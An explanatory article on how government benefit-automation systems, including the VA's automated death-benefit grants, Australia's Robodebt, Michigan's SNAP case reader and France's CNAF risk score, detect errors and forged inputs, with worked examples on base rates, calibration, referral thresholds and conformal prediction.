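# How Government AI Systems Check Their Own Decisions and Detect Manipulated Inputs

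## How a government AI system decides, and where a check can sit

Government agencies decide very large numbers of individual cases, such as who gets food aid, how much a veteran's widow receives, and whether a family was overpaid. Software now does part of that work by reading application forms, comparing them with other records, calculating amounts, ranking cases by risk, drafting letters and, in some programs, sending payments with no official involved. The software can make an error, such as misreading a wage, or it can work as designed on falsified input. Agencies build in checks against both problems, and what a check can find depends on the kind of system and on when in the decision it runs.

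### The systems in use

A rule engine takes set actions when conditions that people wrote in advance are met. Michigan's food-aid program uses one for households with a 24-month benefit period, which must return a form near the halfway point. If nobody has logged the form by the tenth day of the twelfth month, the state's database issues a closure notice, according to a hearing decision from Michigan LARA, the state's licensing and regulatory department. The rule tests only whether the log has an entry, so a household gets the same notice whether it never sent the form or a clerk mislaid it.

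A statistical risk score uses past cases to estimate how likely a new case is to have some property. France's family-benefits fund (CNAF), which pays 13.8 million households a month, put a new one into service in January 2026. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) describes it as a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about a household and converts the total into a probability, in this case of an overpayment of at least €600 that has run for at least six months. The fund fitted the weights to 12,000 randomly selected cases that inspectors had examined. Other things equal, the odds of such an overpayment are 2.6 to 2.7 times as high for a household that gets more than €250 a month of the in-work benefit as for one that gets none. Inspectors choose whom to check from a ranked list but may depart from it, so the score influences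 who is checked but does not set anyone's benefit. A coalition that includes the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net has been challenging the fund's scoring before France's highest administrative court since October 2024, arguing that it targets the poorest.

Large language models, which developers train on large amounts of text, can answer questions about a document without a prior description of its layout. This makes them attractive for reading pay stubs, utility bills and handwritten forms. Mass Market Retailers' *Hypercell for SNAP brings next generation AI to state benefit systems* describes one such product, a model that processes both images and text and, according to its vendor, handles more than 30 types of eligibility document. Michigan already uses an "AI case reading tool" on food-aid files. The tool helps staff review each case line by line and flags discrepancies before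 benefits are paid, while staff remain responsible for the decision, as News From The States' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports. It runs on Vertex AI, Google's platform for generative AI and other machine-learning models. The tool probably uses a language model to read the files, though the state's description does not confirm this.

Agencies also chain these parts together. *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA OIG), describes a system the department has used since 2020. The system extracts data from scanned death certificates and claim forms, applies fixed rules to the data, and then writes the decision, authorizes the payment and sends the letter. If a claim meets every rule, the system can grant it without staff involvement.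 It cannot refuse a claim, so any claim it cannot grant goes to staff.

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has different rules for these technologies in SNAP, the federal food-aid program. Under its *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a state notifies the department if it wants to use a rule-following bot for routine tasks, but needs approval first if it wants to use machine learning or logic that flags case records for extra review. In *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), the ACLU of Michigan has asked the state for its approval papers and for any accuracy tests of the case reader.

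Banks and insurers run similar software, but a family refused food aid by the state can't turn to another provider the way a refused bank customer can. OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* argues that governments' influence over people's lives gives them a higher duty of care than companies have. The law also requires agencies to give reasons. A US veterans' decision notice must summarize the evidence, cite the law and list the findings in the claimant's favor, so a decision can fail because of a defective letter even when the payment is correct. The inspector general found legal or procedural deficiencies in nearly all the automated death-benefit cases. In France, *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), by the national rights ombudsman (Défenseur des droits), lists poorly reasoned notices among the recurring faults that follow benefit checks.

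An official who misunderstands a rule mishandles only their own cases, but a faulty rule in software affects every case it is applied to until someone repairs it. This happened at Michigan's unemployment agency after 2013, when a system named MiDAS treated any discrepancy in the data, however minor, as fraud. The state's auditor later reviewed 22,000 of its fraud findings and found that 93% involved no fraud, according to News From The States. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) argues for automation on the grounds that a common algorithm gives more consistent results than a large staff, and that correcting it may be easier than retraining everyone. Correction does seem easier once someone has found the fault, but finding it may be harder, because a rule that is wrong in the same way everywhere produces no disagreement between similar cases to alert a supervisor.

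### One claim from form to payment

In this invented example, a food-aid program pays a monthly benefit of $600 minus 30% of income. (Real programs start from net income, which depends on household size and expenses.) The claimant has one job, and her pay stub shows a monthly wage of $1,450, so she is due 600 − 0.30 × 1,450 = $165. The system records her wage as $1,045, with the zero in the wrong place, and pays her $286.50. That is $121.50 too much each month, and the agency may later want it back.

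| Step | What happens to this claim | What can go wrong | A check that could sit here |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intake | The claimant uploads a form and a pay stub | A page or signature is missing; the form contradicts an attachment; the stub is a forgery | Test for completeness; comparison of form and attachments; test of the document's authenticity |
| Data extraction | Software turns the image into data and records $1,045 | Misread digits; a figure from the wrong line | Second reading of the image, by software or a person |
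| Matching with other records | The system looks for the employer's wage report, which has not arrived | The record is late, out of date or about somebody else | Comparison with the employer's figure; a flag if no figure exists |
| Calculation | 600 − 0.30 × 1,045 = 286.50 | Wrong formula; last year's rates | Recalculation by a separate program |
| Decision | The rules grant the claim | A rule misstates the law, or no rule fits the case | Referral, in which the system declines to decide and passes the case to a person |
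| Notice | A letter states the income and the benefit | The letter omits the reasons or contradicts the decision | Comparison of letter and decision; the claimant's own reading |
| Payment | $286.50 goes out, and again next month | Wrong amount or wrong account | Review before release; audit of paid cases |

Intake failures can be simple. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes a burial claim in which a veteran's surviving spouse marked "no" for transport costs but attached a funeral receipt listing $735 for transport. The Department of Veterans Affairs' software paid the burial and plot allowances correctly. It did not refer the claim to a person or alert the spouse to the error, because it had no rules to ensure transport benefits were handled properly. Pennsylvania checks a little later, after staff have worked on the file and before formal quality review. According to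 Times Observer's *State unveils system to reduce SNAP error rates* (2025), supervisors there get daily reports that flag missing signatures and possible mistakes in wages and deductions, and a pilot helped staff pick out more than 1,000 cases for another look.

The claim in our running example goes wrong at extraction, when the figures are read from the pay stub. State of Michigan's *Revolutionizing Smart Benefit Systems* (2024) describes using optical character recognition, software that turns pictures of text into editable text, on both printed and handwritten forms. Caseworkers who type in figures by hand can also misplace a zero. U.S. Digital Response's *SNAP Payment Accuracy Playbook* found that caseworkers commonly use more than a dozen systems, interfaces and manuals to complete a single case. France has tried to remove the extraction step, so that no one has to read a pay stub. Income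 declarations for two of its main benefits now arrive already filled in with data from employers and benefit bodies. A year after the change, claimants confirm 96% of them without asking for a correction, according to CNAF.

The action a match triggers matters as much as the match itself. A Georgia bot prepares some food-aid renewals, compares the application with the eligibility system's records, and flags any mismatch for a worker. A Texas bot looks for a perfect match with death records. When it finds one for a person who lives alone, it updates the case to send a notice of adverse action without waiting for a worker, so a living person could lose their food aid because of a mistaken death record. USDA lists both bots as changes that states only need to notify it about.

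At the decision step, the check is often a warning to an official. Staff who rate veterans' disability claims get such warnings from a rules-based program, and they can override a warning that does not fit the evidence or current policy. VA OIG (2026) reported 50,800 overrides in one period from April to September. Referral, by contrast, requires the software to identify its own doubtful cases. If it uses a confidence score to do this, the score must be well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the cases rated 90% sure are right.

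The claimant knows her wage, so the notice gives her a chance to catch an error. She may be more likely to report one that leaves her with too little. In another decision from Michigan LARA, a claimant asked for a hearing to dispute the $24 a month the state had awarded her from January 2026. Someone who receives $121.50 too much has less reason to write in, and may not notice.

### Self-checks, outside checks and manipulation

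A self-check tests an output using only the system's own model, rules and case data. An outside check uses evidence the system did not have, such as a new interview, an employer's record or an independent audit. The distinction does not depend on who or what carries out the check. A program that fetches an employer's wage report performs an outside check, but an official who rereads the same file does not, because rereading adds no outside evidence.

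In the running claim, recalculating the benefit is a self-check, and the claim passes it because 600 minus 30% of 1,045 is 286.50. Rereading the stub is also a self-check, and it would probably expose the mistake because the correct figure is in the file. The employer's report would also expose the mistake once it arrived.

Now suppose the system read the stub correctly, but the claimant had altered it to show $1,045. The recorded wage and the payment would be the same as before. The first case is an error, a wrong result that nobody intended. The second is manipulation, because someone deliberately changed an input to obtain a decision that the true facts and the rules do not support. Rereading the altered stub would confirm the false figure, but comparing it with the employer's report would still reveal the discrepancy.

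### False alarms, missed errors and base rates

A flag is a signal that a case or document may contain an error or manipulation and needs attention. If the case has nothing wrong with it, the flag is a false alarm. An error that produces no flag is a missed error. How many flags are right depends on the quality of the detector and on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that have the problem.

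Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims, and 100 of them (1%) contain a forgery. Its detector catches 90% of forgeries and wrongly flags 5% of honest claims. It therefore flags 90 forgeries, misses 10, and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 honest claims. Of the 585 flags, 90 are right, or about 15%. An official who treated each flag as proof would accuse more than five honest people for every forger.

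More of the same detector's flags would be correct if the problem were more common. In the random sample behind the French score, 18% of households had a large, long-running overpayment. At that base rate, a detector that catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would produce 1,620 correct flags and 410 false alarms per 10,000 cases, so about 80% of its flags would be right. A crude test may therefore work well for ordinary mistakes in income and badly for forgery. French results fit this pattern. CNAF reports that in 2024 inspectors carried out 166,000 checks prompted by an older version of the score and classed 7% of them as fraud. That 7% is not the score's success rate, because the score is designed to detect overpayments, but it does indicate how rarely a high-risk file turns out to be fraudulent.

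Fewer figures are available for Michigan's case reader. A senior official told state senators in March 2026 that the tool had done 17,500 reads in three months and that about 1,500 of them had caught more than $150,000 of potential payment errors, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). That is roughly $100 per flagged read. The total covers errors the tool flagged, whether or not staff confirmed them. Judging the tool would require knowing what share of the flags staff confirmed and how many errors were in files it passed as clean. A count of flags can't provide the second number. The French fund estimates its equivalent by fully checking 6,000 randomly drawn files every year, whatever their scores.

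## Errors against the program's rules, the law and the facts

A benefit decision can be checked for errors against three standards: the program's rules, the law and the facts. The program's rules are the agency's instructions, both the manual that staff follow and the conditions coded into the software. The law is the statute and regulations that those instructions should carry out. The facts are whatever is true of the claimant, whether or not it is in the file.

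A decision can meet one standard and fail another. In the running food-aid claim, the program's formula gives $286.50 for the recorded wage of $1,045, but the claimant earned $1,450, so the payment follows the rules but is factually wrong. A payment can also be correct while the letter is legally defective. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) manual prescribes the order of entries on an internal summary called the code sheet, and a sheet in the wrong order violates the manual but probably no other standard.

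An error of fact often makes the result unlawful too, because the law bases the benefit on real income. Keeping the standards separate still helps, because different errors need different fixes. An agency can fix a misread wage by correcting the record, but if a rule misstates the law, the agency has to rewrite the rule and review every decision it produced.

### Verification, validation and the test oracle

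Software engineers similarly distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking whether a program follows its specification, the written description of what it should do, and validation means checking whether the specification is right.

VA OIG's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates* examines the burial-benefit software that mishandled the $735 transport receipt. From a sample of 150 automated claims, the inspector general estimated that 83% contained an error. The software got 90% of burial allowances and 95% of plot allowances right, but it improperly processed 79% of transport claims, for which it lacked the necessary rules. Verification could easily miss this failure, since a tester who checked the existing rules one by one might have passed them all. The department's manual was also at fault, because its sections on transport costs gave conflicting instructions.

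Any test needs an independent way to know the right answer, which testers call an oracle. A calculator is enough for 600 − 0.30 × 1,045, but someone has to work through the medical evidence to determine whether a veteran died of a condition linked to military service. Expected answers taken from the system's own specification are convenient but repeat any mistake in it, and this shared error lets the system pass. Sterling Thomas, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, made a similar point at a House hearing on VA's use of AI. He asked for "solid, reliable, ground-truth data" before anyone applies data science to the problem, as FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports.

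The reference needed to detect legal errors can be easy to obtain, because statutes are public. A system's rules include a statute only if someone has written it in, so comparing a letter with the statute is an outside check even if the reviewer collects no new evidence about the claimant.

### The automated death benefits at Veterans Affairs

The inspector general's review of April 2026 applied this kind of check to a monthly benefit for the survivors of veterans whose deaths were linked to their military service. The Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), the part of the department that pays benefits, had granted about 8,100 of these claims automatically from September 2023 through August 2024. Early testing had suggested a higher risk of error where the cause of death involved high blood pressure. VA OIG therefore sampled 80 of the roughly 1,000 grants involving high blood pressure and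 80 of the others, and checked each decision against the law and the manual. Each sampled case involving high blood pressure represents about 12 decisions, and each of the others represents about 90.

| Problem | Main standard | Sampled decisions with the problem (of 160) | Best estimate for all 8,119 grants | Lower limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision does not properly list the evidence | Law | 160 | 8,119 | 7,969 |
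| Letter omits favorable findings | Law | 145 | 7,166 | 7,020 |
| Decision lacks the long-form explanation | Manual | 159 | 8,107 | 7,881 |
| Code sheet is in the wrong order | Manual | 134 | 6,493 | 5,654 |
| Payment is wrong | Law and facts | 9 | 418 | 189 |

The published figure of at least 8,000 grants with a legal or procedural deficiency comes from the first row. Most decisions listed only the death certificate, although the system may also have relied on other documents, such as proof that the claimant was the surviving spouse. A favorable finding is a fact decided in the claimant's favor, for example that the death was service-connected. Officials must normally accept it in later decisions, so a survivor whose letter omits it may not know she has this protection.

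The available evidence supported most of the grants. The inspector general estimated that at least 2% of decisions led to wrong payments, totaling at least $2.7 million. These minimums are deliberately cautious because they are projected from only nine cases. The best estimates are 418 decisions, or about 5%, and $6.7 million, with a 90% confidence interval of $1.6 million to $11.8 million. The dollar amounts include underpayments, since the software sometimes set the wrong start date or left out an allowance for a caregiver. The review covered only grants, so it gives no error rate for claims that the software passed to staff.

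One of the wrong payments resulted from a mistaken word match. *VA Computer System Paid Out Millions in Improper DIC Benefits* (Lostritto, 2026) describes a veteran with service-connected hypertension who died in 2023 of respiratory failure and lung disease, with pulmonary hypertension contributing to the death. Pulmonary hypertension is a different condition, and this veteran's was not service-connected, but the software treated the two as one and granted the claim. Linking them would have required a medical opinion. By December 2024 the survivor had received $22,692, according to *A VA system paid out millions in 'improper' claims* (Nieberg, 2026).

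Nearly all the decisions broke requirements about what a decision or letter must contain, but only about one in twenty led to a wrong payment. Lostritto, a lawyer who represents veterans, also writes that the system approved thousands of claims incorrectly, but that description does not distinguish between these two kinds of error.

VBA disputed the inspector general's legal conclusions, writing that its automated decisions comply with all legal requirements. It said the law sets no minimum number of favorable findings and does not require them to be in the decision rather than the letter. This was not a good answer, because the letters' "Findings of Facts" section typically listed no findings and sent the reader to a generic attachment of legal criteria. VBA's own pension staff had agreed with the inspector general on this point in May 2025. Still, VBA and the inspector general read the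 same statute differently, and an inspector general cannot settle its meaning as a court can.

VBA also objected that the review did not explain how the hypertension claims compared with the rest. The published figures imply five wrong payments in the hypertension sample and four in the other. That split gives 5 × 12 + 4 × 90 = 420, close to the published 418, and no other split of the nine comes near it. That would be about 6% of the hypertension sample and 5% of the other, which gives little support to the early suspicion about hypertension claims. The inspector general replied that it had never concluded these claims were more prone to error.

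The review had no matching sample of death claims decided by staff, so it cannot show whether people make fewer errors than the software. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) estimated that, elsewhere in the department, claims processors made at least one error in about 34% of 27,100 cases that involved reducing a veteran's compensation. Those cases involve different work under different requirements, so the two error rates can't be used to compare people with software.

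### Why the agency's own checks missed the problem

VBA reviewed its automated decisions using a separate checklist, which covered incorrectly extracted data, departures from the automation rules and claims that the software had wrongly granted. The checklist omitted some of the elements that the law requires in a letter, as well as the explanation of the decision, the code sheet, and details such as the date each document arrived. A reviewer could therefore complete it correctly and still pass a letter that listed no favorable findings.

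In its reply, VBA defended having separate checklists for staff and software. It argued that the staff checklists exist to catch human variance, and that software following fixed requirements has none. Software does not forget paragraphs as staff might, but that consistency also means that a required paragraph missing from the template will be missing from nearly every letter. Carefully comparing a handful of letters with the statute would expose the fault. The agency needed to make that comparison when it launched the software, and again whenever the law or the template changed.

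As early as April 2020, a VBA analyst reported through the department's defect-tracking system that automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. (The inspector general dates the automation from May 2020, but VBA's reply says it began in November 2019, which would explain the April report.) The service in charge reasoned that the decision would list the certificate and the letter would list the application, and that together they met the legal duty. It changed nothing, and the report was closed within the month. The inspector general later found letters that described the evidence in phrases such as "Proof of the Veteran's death", without the form numbers and dates that the manual requires. The software was working as its owners intended, so their reading of the law was a bigger obstacle than detecting the problem.

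An agency can also remove an error by changing the standard. The manual required a long-form explanation of each decision, and 159 of the 160 sampled decisions lacked one. VBA staff said that claims processors in the field often used the short form too. After the inspector general's briefing in March 2025, the department deleted the requirement, so later decisions with only a short explanation no longer count as deficient on that point. The change may well have been sensible, since the inspector general agreed that a short explanation is often enough. But because an agency can change its own rules, a fall in the error rate measured against them is weak evidence of better decisions.

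Another 20 decisions from September and October 2025 had similar errors. VA OIG closed two of its three recommendations on July 8, 2026, one for a stricter checklist and one for legal advice on what the department had told Congress about the automation. The third, to make the decisions and letters comply, was still open in late August. VBA has set a target of October 31, 2026 for that work, which depends on a move to a new software platform.

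### Robodebt

Australia's scheme to recover supposed welfare overpayments, known as Robodebt, used a faulty rule that created debts people did not owe. Income support depends on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office's records show what an employer paid over a longer period, often a whole financial year. The welfare department had compared the two for years and treated a mismatch as a sign of possible overpayment. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, asking the employer for detailed pay records. According to the overview by the royal commission that later investigated the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the government adopted a plan in 2015 to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, as far as possible without staff.

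The system asked each recipient to go online and explain the mismatch. If the person did not reply, could not account for the difference or confirmed the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had stated. If the resulting average was more than the person could earn before losing benefit, the system raised a debt, which could carry a 10% penalty.

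Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight minus 30% of income. A woman earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. She claims the benefit only while she has no work, and truthfully declares zero income.

| | 13 fortnights in work, no benefit | 13 fortnights on benefit | Whole year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual income per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 | $26,000 in total |
| Averaged income per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 | $26,000 in total |
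| Benefit due on actual income | None claimed | $600 | $7,800 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | None claimed | $300 | $3,900 |

She was entitled to all of the $7,800 she received. The averaged figures make it look as though she was due only $3,900, so the system bills her for the other $3,900 and may add a $390 penalty. The arithmetic is correct, but she never had an income of $1,000 in any fortnight.

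If the employer had stated exactly when she worked, the system would have assigned $2,000 to each fortnight she worked and found no debt. But employers only had to give the financial year.

Averaging does less harm in some cases, which may have made it look reasonable. Had she been on benefit all year, she would have been due nothing in the working fortnights and $600 in the rest, again $7,800. Averaged income gives the same total, 26 × $300, because the benefit falls in a straight line as income rises over that range. If she had earned $3,000 in each working fortnight, she would still have been due $7,800, because a benefit cannot fall below zero, but averaging would have given 26 × $150 = $3,900. The method is therefore reliable only when earnings are steady or vary within a narrow range. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission, argues in Austaxpolicy that assuming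 steady earnings is especially poor for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

According to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, income averaging neither produced accurate results nor complied with the Social Security Act 1991, which based entitlement on actual fortnightly income. Averaging did follow the program's own rules, because the designers intended it. The software also had ordinary defects. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or counted earnings twice because it failed to match an employer's name. Like Michigan's MiDAS, the scheme treated a discrepancy as conclusive.

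In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the department responsible for social security policy warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A February 2015 briefing to ministers recorded that department's advice that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet the following month did not mention averaging, and said that the way officials assessed income would not change.

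An outside check also failed. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. A reviewer who must rely on the agency for key documents has no independent standard for judging whether its decisions are correct. The scheme continued until after the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. The government later cancelled the debts based on averaging and repaid what it had collected.

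### What a self-check could have caught

The VA software could easily have caught the missing evidence by comparing its record of processed documents with the list in the decision. It could have caught missing favorable findings in a similar way. To grant a claim, the software had to establish that the death was service-connected and that the claimant was eligible, so it could have checked that the letter stated both points. The case data were sufficient for both checks, but the software had no instruction to run them, and someone would have had to consult the statute to write one.

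In the hypertension case, the software had access to both the death certificate and the veteran's list of service-connected conditions. Running the same matching rule again would only have repeated the mistake. A check that compared the full names of the conditions would have flagged the claim and could then have referred it to a person, though it could not have supplied the medical opinion.

The most obvious self-check would have missed Robodebt's errors. Robodebt averaged annual income across 26 fortnights, and an accountant might test that split by adding the fortnightly amounts back up. If an employer reported $26,000, 26 amounts of $1,000 would match it. Averaging always preserves the total, so this check passes however wrong the individual fortnightly amounts are.

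The department could have used its own data for a better check, by testing whether the person might have earned the whole amount in fortnights when she was not on benefit. In the example she could have, so the tax record does not contradict her declarations and gives no ground for a debt. If someone was on benefit all year and declared $10,000 but the employer reported $26,000, the $16,000 gap is a real mismatch to investigate, because all of that year's earnings should have been declared. Even then, the department can't tell from the annual total which fortnights were wrong. It needs payslips or the employer's pay records, which staff used to check.

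The department also had statistical evidence that its replacement for that check was weak. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department after receiving a letter. Many letters concerned debts from years earlier and went to whatever address the department still had on file. Because most people did not respond, a lack of response was poor evidence that the employer's figure correctly reflected a person's fortnightly income.

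### Law written as code

One proposed solution is for agencies to write the law itself in a formal language, so that the program's rules can no longer differ from the law. Inria, a French research institute, developed the programming language Catala for this purpose. Programmers and lawyers work through a statute together and place each piece of code beside the passage it implements. Catala can also directly express a general rule with exceptions, which is how legislators often write.

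This would have helped in both cases. The statute on VA decision notices lists what they must contain, and a program built from that list could refuse to issue a letter with the favorable findings left blank. A faithful version of the Australian Act would require the income in a particular fortnight. To use the employer's annual total instead, a programmer would have had to add a step dividing it by 26, with no passage of law beside it in the code. A lawyer reading the program would have had a good chance of spotting that step.

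But someone still has to decide what a rule means before writing it as code. The VA officials who closed the 2020 defect report believed that listing a certificate and an application satisfied the duty to summarize the evidence. If they had encoded that belief, the program would have certified every letter as compliant. Even one word can be hard to encode. In 2022 Congress required VA to describe how it would apply the principle that automation "should not be end-to-end". The department's lawyers advised that "should" made this an aspiration, and that VA could go on paying some survivors automatically. A programmer might reasonably have read the same words as a ban on decisions without human involvement.

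Some legal tests are also hard to write as exact rules. In a chapter of *Automated States* (2023), edited by Bednarz and Zalnieriute, the legal scholar Terry Carney describes how Australia stopped judging whether each disability pension applicant was really unable to work and instead required a minimum score on impairment tables. The score is easy to compute, but it measures something somewhat different from the applicant's ability to work. Carney also warns that an agency that automates a discretionary decision may fail to exercise its discretion lawfully. In such cases, it seems safer for code to handle only the clear conditions and refer the rest to a person.

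Encoding the law formally helps even less with errors of fact. A perfect encoding of the food-aid rules would still pay the wrong benefit if a claimant's wage was misread. The two kinds of error also need different people to check for them, since a lawyer can check the encoding once for all claimants, but somebody has to establish each claimant's wage separately.

Code that outsiders can read makes it easier to check whether a system follows the law. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available for independent expert scrutiny, and that the government consider a body with power to audit automated decisions. The Australian Government has accepted all 56 recommendations that it counted, some of them only in principle. Publication would probably have mattered more to Robodebt than a better programming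 language. The department's lawyers had already explained the objection to averaging in plain English in 2014, but people outside government could not read their advice.

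## Confidence scores and referring doubtful cases to a person

Software that follows correct rules will still misread some documents, as when it read a wage of $1,450 as $1,045 in the example claim. Many systems give each reading or decision a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance it is right. An agency can then let the software decide high-scoring cases and send the doubtful ones to staff. This works only if the score tends to be lower when the software is wrong.

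### Measuring calibration

Nobody can test calibration, the match between confidence and actual accuracy, on one case, because a claim rated 90% sure is simply right or wrong. Testers need a batch of cases with known answers. They group the cases by confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share that is right, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

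ECE = sum over all groups of (cases in the group ÷ all cases) × |share right − average confidence|

Here are invented results for the wages that a system read from 1,000 pay stubs:

| Confidence | Stubs | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of all stubs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% or more | 600 | 98% | 96% | 2 points | 1.2 |
| 80% to 95% | 300 | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 3.0 |
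| Below 80% | 100 | 70% | 45% | 25 points | 2.5 |

The ECE is 6.7 percentage points, usually written 0.067. The system is overconfident in every group, most of all on the stubs that are hardest for it.

The result depends on how the tester groups the cases. Suppose a system rates 500 stubs 95% sure and gets 85% of them right, and rates another 500 at 85% and gets 95% right. Each half is off by 10 points, but a tester who puts them all in one group finds an average confidence of 90%, an accuracy of 90% and no error. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore relies mainly on the Brier score, which needs no groups. It takes the difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), squares it, and averages over all cases. A reading rated 0.9 adds 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A model gets the best expected score by reporting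 its true chance of being right.

Testers also have to measure confidence at the level where the agency uses it. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) lists several such levels, from a fragment of text to a whole document. If a claim depends on ten fields and the software reads each one correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, it reads all ten correctly in only about 82% of claims (0.98¹⁰). Well-calibrated scores for individual fields can therefore make the whole claim seem safer than it is.

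A confidence score used for referral has to separate right answers from wrong ones, as well as being well calibrated. Software that gets 93.4% of claims right and rates every claim 93.4% sure is perfectly calibrated, but its scores give the agency no way to choose which claims to refer. Researchers usually measure separation with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1.

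### Choosing which claims to refer

Suppose software decides 1,000 claims. It gets 16 (2%) of the 800 claims with the highest confidence scores wrong, and 50 (25%) of the other 200. If the agency refers those 200 to staff, who get 10% of them wrong, total errors fall from 66 to 36.

| Policy | Errors by software | Errors by staff | Total errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software decides all 1,000 claims | 66 | 0 | 66 |
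| Staff decide the 200 least confident claims | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| Staff decide 200 claims picked at random | about 53 | 20 | about 73 |

The gain comes entirely from the score's ability to identify likely errors. If the score were no better than chance, referral would take the same staff time and increase the number of errors, assuming staff still err on 10% of the cases they receive. That 10% is a guess until someone measures how staff treat referred cases.

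Referring doubtful claims to staff reduces automation but improves accuracy. In this example, software decides 80% of claims instead of 100%, and its error rate falls from 6.6% to 2%. A stricter cut-off would lower that rate further, but total errors would stop falling once the software was more accurate than staff on the additional claims being referred.

The best cut-off also depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose a wrong payment does as much harm as the cost of ten reviews, and staff err on 10% of the claims they review. Referring a claim with a 25% risk of error then prevents 0.15 errors on average. That is worth 1.5 reviews and takes only one, so referral is worthwhile. At a 15% risk, referral prevents only 0.05 errors, worth half a review. The break-even point is a 20% risk, so the software should decide a claim itself when its confidence is above 80%. This calculation requires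 calibrated scores, whereas picking the 200 claims with the lowest scores only requires the scores to rank claims correctly.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has used a cut-off of this kind since its 2014 survey of workplace injuries. Employers describe each injury in their own words, and the bureau turns the descriptions into standard codes for details such as the job, the injury and the body part. A model trained on past cases assigns a code if its confidence exceeds a threshold, and people code the rest. The model assigned 26% of occupation codes in 2014, about 85% of all codes in 2019 and about 92% for 2021 and 2022. According to bureau slides, staff chose the threshold by trying different values, using the human code wherever the model's confidence was too low, and comparing the combined results with a gold standard. Combined accuracy is the right quantity to optimize because it includes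 the mistakes people make on the cases they receive. An agency that pays benefits might want a more cautious threshold, because a wrong decision can leave someone without rent money, which is more serious than a slight distortion in a statistic.

Germany's family-benefits office sorts cases by fixed conditions. Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Weisung 201906007 vom 20.06.2019* (2019), an internal directive, covers families who report that a child has left school to start a degree. Software reads the enrolment certificate and checks whether it comes from a known German university, names the right child, covers a current period, and mentions a semester off or part-time study. If the checks find no problem, the system drafts a decision. Otherwise it sends staff a note of its findings. Staff decide in both cases, so referral affects how much work is already done when an official opens the file. The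 agency still listed certificate recognition among its AI systems in January 2026 (Bundesagentur für Arbeit, 2026).

The 2019 directive asked staff to email the developers when they noticed a misread certificate. These reports help developers fix individual faults, but they can't establish an error rate or calibrate a confidence score because they leave out the errors that staff miss.

### Conformal prediction

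A confidence threshold that worked on past cases is not guaranteed to work on new ones. Conformal prediction provides a guarantee by replacing the single answer with a set of possible answers, large enough to contain the true one at a chosen rate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the method makes no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data.

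Take a model that reads whether a pay stub covers a week, two weeks or a month. A mistake here could double someone's recorded income. The agency sets up the method as follows:

1. It holds out 99 stubs with a known pay period, none of which the developers used to train the model.
2. It runs the model on each stub to get a probability for every pay period. The stub's score is 1 minus the probability of the correct period, so a high score marks a stub on which the model did badly.
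3. It picks the error rate it will tolerate, called alpha, here 0.1. It sorts the 99 scores and finds the one in position (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.1) = 90. This 90th smallest score is the cut-off. (If the sum doesn't give a whole number, it rounds up.)
4. For each new stub, it keeps every pay period for which 1 minus the probability is no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.70, the set contains every pay period with a probability of at least 30%. For a pay stub with probabilities of 85% for a month, 10% for two weeks and 5% for a week, the set contains only a month, and the software can proceed. If the probabilities are 50%, 42% and 8%, the set contains two pay periods, so the agency refers the stub to a person.

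The true answer lies in the set with probability at least 1 minus alpha, or 90%. This is because, if the new stub comes from the same pool as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and 90 of those places are at or below the cut-off. The 90% is an average over possible draws of held-out stubs, and the true rate for any one draw of 99 will typically be a few points higher or lower.

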